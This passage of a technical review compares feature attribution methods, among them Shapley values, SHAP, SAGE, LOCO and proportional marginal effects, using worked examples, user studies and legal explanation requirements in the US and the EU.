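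### Choosing a set of features

In feature selection, an analyst looks for a small set of features that predicts well, perhaps because each measurement costs money. A suppressor can be well worth measuring. Analysts commonly rank the features by Shapley value and keep the top few, but Fryer and colleagues give a small example in which this fails. We can read their example as a choice among age and two identical blood pressure readings, where each set of features is scored by how well it predicts the disease.

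| Features | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| age | 0 |
| either reading | 7 |
| both readings | 7 |
| age and either reading | 10 |
| all three | 10 |

Age contributes nothing when it is added first and 3 otherwise, so its Shapley value is 3 × 2/3 = 2. The two readings share the remaining 8 points equally. An analyst who keeps the top two features therefore keeps both readings and scores 7, although age and one reading would score 10. The readings get equal credit under the symmetry axiom, and no other axiom gives the second less credit for repeating the first.

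Leave-one-out assigns 3 to age and 0 to each reading, so an analyst who relied on it might drop both readings. Comparing the feature sets directly avoids both mistakes. Fryer and colleagues point out that an exact Shapley calculation has to evaluate every set anyway.

They also ran four simulations. In three of them, they compared the average size of the SHAP values with SAGE, a global method that applies the Shapley value to a model's loss.

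| Simulated data | Best choice | SHAP | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome is $X_1 + X_2 + X_3$ plus noise, and $Z$ is the same sum plus other noise. | $X_1, X_2, X_3$ | $Z$ 1.4, others 1.1 each | $Z$ 1, others 4 each |
| $X_1$ affects the outcome only through $X_2$ and $X_3$. | $X_2, X_3$ | 1.43, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.0003, 0.0797, 0.0787 |
| $X_1$ matters only by interacting with $X_2$ and $X_3$. | $X_1$ and one other | 0.97, 1.52, 1.48 | 4.6, 5.8, 5.9 |

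SHAP led to the wrong choice in all three simulations and SAGE only in the last. In the first, SHAP chose $Z$ and two of the three causes, with which the best possible model explains 62.5% of the variance, compared with 75% for the three causes. In the fourth simulation, the outcome was the maximum of three variables, and the third was nearly always the largest. The third variable alone predicted the outcome as well as all three together, but the Shapley values were 70, 151 and 325, so the two useless variables got 40% of the credit.

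The first simulation also shows how much the attributions depend on the fitted model. An ideal model would ignore $Z$, which adds no information once the three causes are known, so interventional SHAP would give $Z$ an attribution of zero. The boosted trees evidently used $Z$ as a shortcut, even though they were trained on a million cases.

### Measuring importance in the data

A scientist may not care about any particular model. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, ask how important a feature is for $\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, the best possible prediction from all the features. A simple answer is LOCO, which stands for "leave out covariates". It measures how much the mean squared error rises when we drop feature $j$ and refit the model:

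$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mu_{-j}(X))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mu(X))^2\big],$$

where $\mu_{-j}$ is the best prediction without feature $j$. If we apply the Shapley rule to the reduction in error, the result is a weighted average of LOCO values over all smaller models.

Verdinelli and Wasserman see little benefit in this average. Most of the smaller models predict badly, so it is unclear why a feature's effect on them should count. They see no reason why importances should add up to a fixed total when features interact. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and find LOCO clearer because it is simply the rise in error. This objection is a little unfair, because an average of rises in error has the same unit as each rise, but the average is harder to explain to a biologist.

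Their main concern is what they call correlation distortion. The Shapley rule splits importance among exact copies of a feature, as with the duplicated income columns, and a copy gets a share even if the formula for the outcome does not contain it. LOCO gives every copy zero because dropping one loses no information. Sharing credit among correlated features doesn't show which ones matter, although some researchers had recommended Shapley values as a solution for such features.

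Verdinelli and Wasserman propose three other axioms:

- **Functional dependence.** A feature's importance is zero exactly when $\mu$ does not depend on it.
- **Freedom from correlation.** Importance does not depend on how the feature is related to the other features.
- **Linear agreement.** If $\mu$ is linear, a feature's importance is its squared coefficient.

One measure that satisfies all three is decorrelated LOCO, essentially the value LOCO would have if the feature were independent of the others, divided by the feature's variance. They call this correction a "Faustian bargain" because it requires predictions for combinations of values that rarely occur, like the impossible applicants discussed earlier. In one of their simulations, the outcome was $5W$ plus noise, and another feature was $3W^2$ plus noise. The measure needs predictions for cases such as $W = 0$ with the other feature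 at 12, where there are no data, and the estimates were much too low.

They therefore recommend a compromise, normalised LOCO, which divides LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In a linear model, it equals the feature's squared coefficient. It doesn't require predictions for unrealistic inputs, but correlation can still distort it in non-linear models. When a feature is strongly correlated with several others, they suggest also calculating LOCO for the whole group.

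*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* questions whether importance should always exclude the effect of correlation between features. In a model of house prices, for example, the number of rooms and the floor area carry overlapping information. An analyst should discount both features for this overlap when asking what each adds to the other, but not when asking which features are useful predictors. The paper proposes a single minimal axiom that a feature's importance is zero exactly when the feature is independent of the outcome *given all the other features*.

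LOCO satisfies this axiom under standard assumptions about the noise, but the Shapley value with a conditional value function does not. The paper also shows that several apparently different methods measure the same thing. For example, if we replace a feature with a random draw from its distribution given the other features, without changing the best possible model, the mean squared error rises by exactly twice LOCO. The axiom has a practical advantage because statisticians have developed tests of conditional independence that limit the rate of false discoveries, whereas keeping the top ten features of a ranking does not.

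The minimal axiom contradicts the statistical association property. In the example with $X_1 = Y - X_2$, the suppressor $X_2$ is independent of the outcome, so the association property requires its attribution to be zero. But once we know $X_1$, learning $X_2$ reveals the outcome, so the minimal axiom requires a non-zero attribution. A biologist therefore has to decide whether she wants features that are informative alone or features that add information to the other features.

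### Spurious features and proportional marginal effects

The opposite of a suppressor is a feature that is associated with the outcome but explains nothing beyond what the other features explain. An example is $X_3$ in our earlier variance decomposition of the model $f = X_1 + X_2$, which doesn't use $X_3$. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent with variance 1, and $X_3$ has a correlation of $\rho$ with $X_1$. By itself, $X_3$ explains $\rho^2/2$ of the variance of $f$. It contributes this amount in the half of the orders where it comes before $X_1$ and nothing in the other half, so its Shapley share is $\rho^2/4$. This reduces the share of $X_1$ from $1/2$ to $1/2 - \rho^2/4$.

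Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, developed the rule that gives $X_3$ zero. Imagine taking features away one at a time and crediting each with the variance that we can no longer explain. The Shapley value weights all orders of removal equally. Proportional marginal effects instead give each order $\pi$ a weight of

$$p(\pi) \;\propto\; \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{w(\text{first } j \text{ features removed})},$$

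where $w(A)$ is the share of the variance lost by removing the set $A$. Orders that begin with dispensable features thus get more weight. If removing some features costs nothing, as with $X_3$, all the weight goes to orders that remove a largest such set first. Herin and colleagues prove that a feature gets zero exactly when it belongs to the largest set the model can do without, provided that no feature is an exact function of the others. The method treats interchangeable features equally, but it is not linear, because the weights depend on the model.

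The next table compares the measures on the suppressor example and on the spurious feature with $\rho = 0.8$. All rows except the last show shares of the outcome's variance.

| Measure | Suppressor example ($X_1$, $X_2$) | Spurious feature ($X_1$, $X_2$, $X_3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation with outcome | 0.50, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.32 |
| Shapley value | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.34, 0.50, 0.16 |
| Proportional marginal effects | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |
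| LOCO | 1, 0.50 | 0.18, 0.50, 0 |
| Normalised LOCO | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

None of these measures gives zero to both the suppressor and the spurious feature. The Shapley value gives both some credit, so a reader can't tell from a modest share whether a feature is informative by itself, useful only in combination, or redundant.

Proportional marginal effects also differ from the Shapley value in how they divide credit among features that do matter. If $f = X_1 + 3X_2 + X_3$ and the correlation between $X_2$ and $X_3$ approaches 1, the Shapley value divides their joint share of the variance equally, while proportional marginal effects divide it in proportion to the squared coefficients, giving 90% to $X_2$.

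This precision is fragile when features are almost identical. In the spurious example, $X_3$ gets zero for any correlation below 1, but at exactly 1 it is a copy of $X_1$ and the two get 1/4 each. At a correlation of 0.99, removing $X_1$ loses only 1% of the variance, so a small estimation error could make the wrong feature look dispensable. Herin and colleagues recommend calculating both the proportional marginal effects and the Shapley values. In the example, an analyst would learn from the first that the model doesn't need $X_3$, and from the second that $X_3$ is still related to the output through another feature.

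### Local and global, model and data

It would be convenient if these different kinds of importance fitted together. Harel and colleagues state three natural demands:

- **Value consistency.** The global value of a set of features is the average of its local values.
- **Importance consistency.** A feature's global importance is the average of its local importances.
- **Data–model consistency.** If a model predicts the outcome perfectly, each feature is as important in the model as in the data.

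They first show that value consistency and importance consistency together conflict with marginal contribution importance (MCI), which defines a feature's importance as its largest marginal contribution to any set of features. MCI suits a biologist who doesn't want to overlook a gene just because other genes carry the same information. It is the smallest measure under which a feature's importance is at least its marginal contribution to the set of all other features and never rises when other features are left out of the analysis.

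Their counterexample has two cases, which could be two patients, and two features, which could be genes.

| Known genes | First patient | Second patient | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Gene A's largest contribution is 1 for each patient, so its local importances average 1. In the column of averages, however, its largest contribution is 0.5. For gene B, the corresponding figures are 1.5 and 1. The conflict arises because the maximum of an average can be smaller than the average of the maxima. The published calculation contains minor errors, but its conclusion is correct.

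The Shapley value avoids this conflict because it is linear, but even then the two requirements are not always useful. When we explain predictions with a conditional value function, every set of features has the same average value, the mean prediction. Each feature's signed attributions therefore average to zero, so its global importance would also be zero. Analysts usually average the absolute values of the attributions instead, which violates importance consistency.

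The second conflict involves data–model consistency. Suppose a table lists height in centimetres and in inches, and height determines the outcome. One perfect model uses only the centimetres and another only the inches. If unused features get zero importance, each column has zero importance in one of the models. By data–model consistency, neither column can then have any importance in the data. Harel and colleagues add the condition that a set of features with any predictive value must contain at least one important feature. It follows that height has no predictive value, which is false.

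They present this last condition as a property of SHAP. Local Shapley values can violate it because positive and negative contributions may cancel. It holds for global Shapley values when adding features never worsens prediction, so the conflict remains in that case.

The demands cannot all be met, and the choice of value function determines which one to give up. A conditional value function gives the two columns equal credit in both models, and the importances can match those in the data, but unused features no longer get zero credit. An interventional value function still gives unused features zero credit, but a researcher who looked only at the first model would then conclude that height in inches is unrelated to the outcome.

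## Which users need which properties

Researchers have asked people what they want from explanations and tested whether explanations improve their decisions. Little of this evidence directly concerns the axioms, so most claims about which users need a property are still based on argument.

### What people say they want

*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI, who rated 12 criteria for a good explanation from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Each expert considered one application (investment advice, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk of reoffending) and up to six tasks, such as improving the model or auditing it. After a short training exercise, 32 end-users with investing experience, recruited online, rated the same criteria for the investment application only.

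The table gives the mean ratings for three tasks, with experts first and end-users second.

| Criterion | Auditing a model | Supporting a decision | Learning about a subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (truthful about how the system works) | 4.54 / 4.78 | 4.14 / 4.31 | 4.20 / 4.28 |
| Translucence (open about the explanation's own limits) | 4.43 / 4.28 | 4.11 / 4.38 | 4.23 / 4.09 |
| Uncertainty (shows how sure the system is) | 4.00 / 4.12 | 4.26 / 4.38 | 3.83 / 4.25 |
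| Stability (similar for similar cases) | 3.83 / 4.12 | 3.83 / 3.94 | 4.17 / 4.38 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.49 / 3.72 | 3.97 / 4.19 | 4.14 / 4.25 |
| Coverage (includes everything the system uses) | 4.37 / 4.19 | 3.11 / 3.59 | 4.00 / 4.09 |
| Interactivity (answers follow-up questions) | 3.89 / 3.97 | 4.29 / 3.81 | 3.86 / 4.03 |

Faithfulness ranked clearly first for auditing. For decision support, several criteria were about equally important, and coverage mattered much less than it did for auditing. Stability ranked high for learning, and experts also ranked it second for improving a model, with a score of 4.27.

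End-users and experts disagreed most about personalisation. For adjusting a system's settings, end-users rated it 4.09 and experts 2.94. Experts rated interactivity higher than end-users did for decision support, but this difference may be due to chance. The groups' ratings of the criteria differed significantly overall, but how those ratings varied from task to task did not differ significantly between the groups. The samples were small, and participants imagined the tasks rather than doing them.

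The 12 criteria do not include efficiency, symmetry, linearity, consistency or implementation invariance. Liao and colleagues do list "completeness", but they mean coverage. Their "stability" corresponds to robustness. Faithfulness comes closest to the remaining axioms, but it is too broad to choose between methods. In the loan model, income's Shapley value is 20, while the applicant would lose 30 points without her income. Both figures are correct, so a user who rates faithfulness 5 hasn't specified which one they want. Translucence requires information that no axiom supplies, such as a note that the attributions depend on a baseline and are not the points the applicant would lose without each feature.

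People may also want different things from the same model. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan et al., 2021), a study that designed mock explanations with 32 laypeople, gives the example of a model that predicts house prices. A seller may want to know how to raise the price, while an estate agent may want to know why the prediction differs from her own. The seller needs recourse, while the agent could use attributions that take a comparable house as the baseline. Feature attribution was only one of the 12 forms of explanation in the study.

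### People who act and people who review

In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Chen, Subhash and colleagues (2022) sort the properties of explanations into four groups: robustness, fidelity to the model, compactness, and homogeneity (explanations are equally good for different groups of people). They argue that the task determines which of these matter. A patient or loan applicant who will act on a list of features needs a short list without false positives, since changing a listed feature should change the output. Someone vetting a risk model for a hospital or court may need a fuller account of the whole model and be willing to spend time on it.

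In a revised version of the paper, Subhash, Chen and colleagues instead compare the applicant with a scientist. The scientist can use her knowledge to rule out false positives, but a false negative may cause her to miss a discovery.

This distinction helps with the dispute over value functions. The conditional value function gives the unused postcode 5.83 points, which is a false positive for an applicant who is thinking of moving. But crediting an unused feature can help a biologist avoid a false negative when the model has dropped a gene in favour of a correlated one.

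A method that gives zero to unused features can still produce false positives. If a model approves anyone who meets at least one of three conditions, the Shapley value credits all three for an applicant who meets them all, even though she could lose any one and still be approved. Leave-one-out gives each condition zero, which suits her better but would mislead a reviewer who wants to know which conditions the approval was based on.

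Subhash and colleagues group efficiency, consistency and zero attribution for unused features under fidelity. Their formula for consistency, unlike the usual one, considers only the effect of removing a feature from the full set. The Shapley value violates this version. Replacing the usual loan model with $25I + 15S$ raises income's attribution, even though removing income lowers the score by fewer points in the new model. A developer who relied on this formula would wrongly expect SHAP to satisfy it.

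They also describe a measure of compactness. Let $p_i$ be the size of a feature's attribution divided by the sum of the sizes of all attributions. The complexity of the explanation is then

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

The complexity measure is 0.69 for the interventional attributions (12.5, 12.5 and 0) and 1.01 for the conditional attributions (5.83, 13.33 and 5.83). An applicant who wants a short explanation therefore has a second reason to want zeros for unused features. However, Subhash and colleagues caution that the measure may not match what people find complex.

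### A test with fraud analysts

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such formal measures predict how people respond to explanations. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets, two on credit and one each on maternal health, income and card fraud. For each case, participants saw a model's risk score, usually with an explanation, and decided whether the case was a risk. They also reported how confident they were and whether the explanation was clear.

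The explanations were Shapley values with eight different value functions. A neural network estimated all of them, so that differences in software would not affect the comparison. The next table gives the results as odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means the same result as with no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average over all explanations.

| How absent features are filled in | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
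|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Means | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniformly random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Interventional | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Interventional, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Altered inputs that reach a target output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| People whose outputs lie in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

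No value function significantly changed accuracy, but the conditional one raised the odds of reporting greater confidence by 58%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, in which people rely too much on a machine. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is worrying, but it does not show that participants followed the model more often when it was wrong. The accuracy results are also imprecise. For the interventional value function, the standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.53 to 1.09, which includes a large loss and a small gain in accuracy.

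The formal measures were poor guides to people's reactions. Comparing a case with people in a chosen output range gave the most concentrated attributions, and filling in zeros did best on a test that deletes the highest-ranked features. But participants found both kinds of explanation confusing. Across individual cases, no formal measure was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and more concentrated attributions were associated with lower confidence. The analysis did not test whether the measures predicted accuracy.

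All eight versions use the Shapley rule, so this experiment compares value functions, not axioms. The screen also showed only the four largest of up to 54 attributions, so participants couldn't have used the fact that the attributions sum to the prediction. To test whether efficiency helps, researchers could keep the value function fixed and show some analysts all the Shapley values and others all the Banzhaf values.

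### Valuing an explanation by its effect on decisions

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. The researcher has to state the possible actions $a$, the unknown facts $s$, and the utility $u(a,s)$ of each action given the facts. The most that information $x$ about a case can be worth is then

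$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid x]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)].$$

The first term is the average result of choosing the best action for each case, and the second is the average result of applying the single best action to every case.

One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy has a utility of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Doing no biopsy always has a utility of 0.5, so a biopsy is worthwhile if the probability of disease is above 0.5. Suppose that 40% of patients are at high risk, with a probability of 0.85, and 60% are at low risk, with a probability of 0.10. Overall, 40% of patients have the disease, so a doctor who knew nothing about individual patients would do no biopsies and get 0.5. With full use of the patients' data, she would do biopsies only on the high-risk group:

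$$0.4 \times 0.85 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.64.$$

The data are therefore worth at most 0.14. Now suppose that doctors without an explanation biopsy 70% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk patients, and we try two explanations.

| | High-risk patients given a biopsy | Low-risk patients given a biopsy | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 20% | 0.550 |
| First explanation | 90% | 10% | 0.602 |
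| Second explanation | 90% | 30% | 0.554 |
| Best possible | 100% | 0% | 0.640 |

The first explanation is worth 0.052, more than half of the 0.09 that the doctors could still gain. The second is worth only 0.004 because it makes doctors more willing to biopsy any patient, and the extra biopsies on healthy patients cancel most of the benefit. A survey of which explanation doctors found more convincing could miss this difference.

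Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has all the features gains nothing from an explanation computed from those features and the prediction. An attribution can help only people who don't make full use of the information they have, regardless of which axioms it satisfies.

They applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting words according to LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than the attributions. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. They were already good at this, and no explanation changed their accuracy by more than about 2 points.

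The same calculation can show how useful an axiom is. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a lender's model uses income or the postcode, and scores 1 for identifying the right one. Her expected score from guessing is 0.5. The interventional attributions differ between the two models, so they raise her score to 1, a gain of 0.5. The conditional attributions are the same for both models, so she gains nothing from them. If she can change the postcode and run the model again, she can identify the right feature without either kind of attribution.

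This approach requires a correct answer and an agreed utility for each outcome. It is of little use to an applicant who wants to know why a lender refused her but has no further decision to make. She may instead have a legal claim to an explanation.

### What the law requires

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender's statement of reasons to be specific and to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. According to the official interpretation, the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not omit a principal reason. According to the same interpretation, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

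These rules imply that unused features should get zero attribution. A lender that used conditional attributions might give the postcode as a reason although its system never scored it. The rules conflict with the statistical association property. If a suppressor variable was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender has to disclose it, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The rules do not require efficiency, because a ranking is enough to find the principal reasons. They do not require recourse either.

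The official interpretation accepts more than one baseline. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 20 for credit history. If the averages for all applicants are 30 and 35, she is 20 points below average on income and 15 below on credit history, so income is the main reason. If the averages for those who only just passed are 22 and 38, the gaps are 12 and 18, so credit history is the main reason. Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. For a model with interactions, the lender must also choose a rule for dividing joint effects, and the interpretation does not specify one.

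The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

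The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Efficiency and linearity don't provide this information, so the company would have to run the model on altered data and report the results.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects them. The organisation that made the decision must explain its main elements and the system's role in it. A feature attribution can help explain the main elements, but it can't show how much weight the organisation gave to the model's score.

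Article 86 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its date may not have changed, but the right it grants depends on a system being classified as high-risk.

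None of these texts mentions an axiom. The American rules come closest, because they limit the reasons to factors the lender scored.

### Properties by user

The table below rates nine properties for five kinds of user. "Needed" means the user is likely to draw a wrong conclusion without the property, and "harmful" means the property can mislead the user or hide something they are looking for. E marks ratings based at least partly on an experiment or survey, and A marks those based on argument, including proofs and worked examples. The table omits affine scale invariance, which everybody needs when features have units.

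Only six of the 45 cells have an E. The two for robustness come from ratings of stability in Liao and colleagues' survey, so they reflect what people say they want. The one for professionals comes from Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' experiment, where neither the interventional nor the conditional value function detectably changed accuracy. The other three come from experiments that tested models without involving users: the simulated error in salary data, WeightedSHAP's rankings, and the search for genes that affect a drug response.

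| Property | Developer | Auditor | Person affected | Professional advised by the model | Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Needed to trace a change in a total, any data (E) | Needed to divide a gap between groups' average scores, any data (A) | Needed for amounts of money, harmless for ranked reasons, any data (A) | Harmless without interactions, harmful with them if she reads shares as losses (A) | Harmful for rankings if features are correlated (E) |
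| Zero for unused features | Needed if features are dependent (A) | If features are dependent, needed to see what the model uses but harmful in a search for proxies (A) | Needed if features are dependent (A) | Harmless in the tabular risk data tested (E) | Harmful if the model has dropped correlated causes (E) |
| Symmetry | Harmless unless columns duplicate each other (A) | Needed to stop a lender choosing the order, if duplicate columns are grouped (A) | Harmful if duplicate columns split the main reason (A) | Harmless unless columns duplicate each other (A) | Harmful for choosing a small set if features are redundant (A) |
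| Linearity | Needed for ensembles and updates, same background data (A) | Needed to average errors by group, any data (A) | Harmless, any data (A) | Needed to compare two diagnoses, same background data (A) | Harmless, any data (A) |
| Consistency | Needed to compare versions, same baseline (A) | Needed to compare versions, same baseline (A) | Harmless, any data (A) | Harmless, any data (A) | Harmless, any data (A) |
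| Demand monotonicity | Harmless, any data (A) | Needed to compare applicants, any data (A) | Needed to compare this year with last year, any data (A) | Needed to compare patients, any data (A) | Harmless, any data (A) |
| Implementation invariance | Harmless, any data (A) | Needed, any data (A) | Needed, any data (A) | Needed, any data (A) | Needed, any data (A) |
| Robustness | Needed if the output changes smoothly (E) | Harmful for cases near a cut-off (A) | Harmful for cases where the best advice changes direction (A) | Needed to compare patients if the output changes smoothly (A) | Needed if the output changes smoothly (E) |
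| Statistical association | Harmful if there are suppressors (A) | Harmful if there are suppressors (A) | Harmful if there are suppressors (A) | Needed if there are suppressors and she reads attributions as signs of disease (A) | Needed to find features informative alone, harmful if features matter only jointly (A) |
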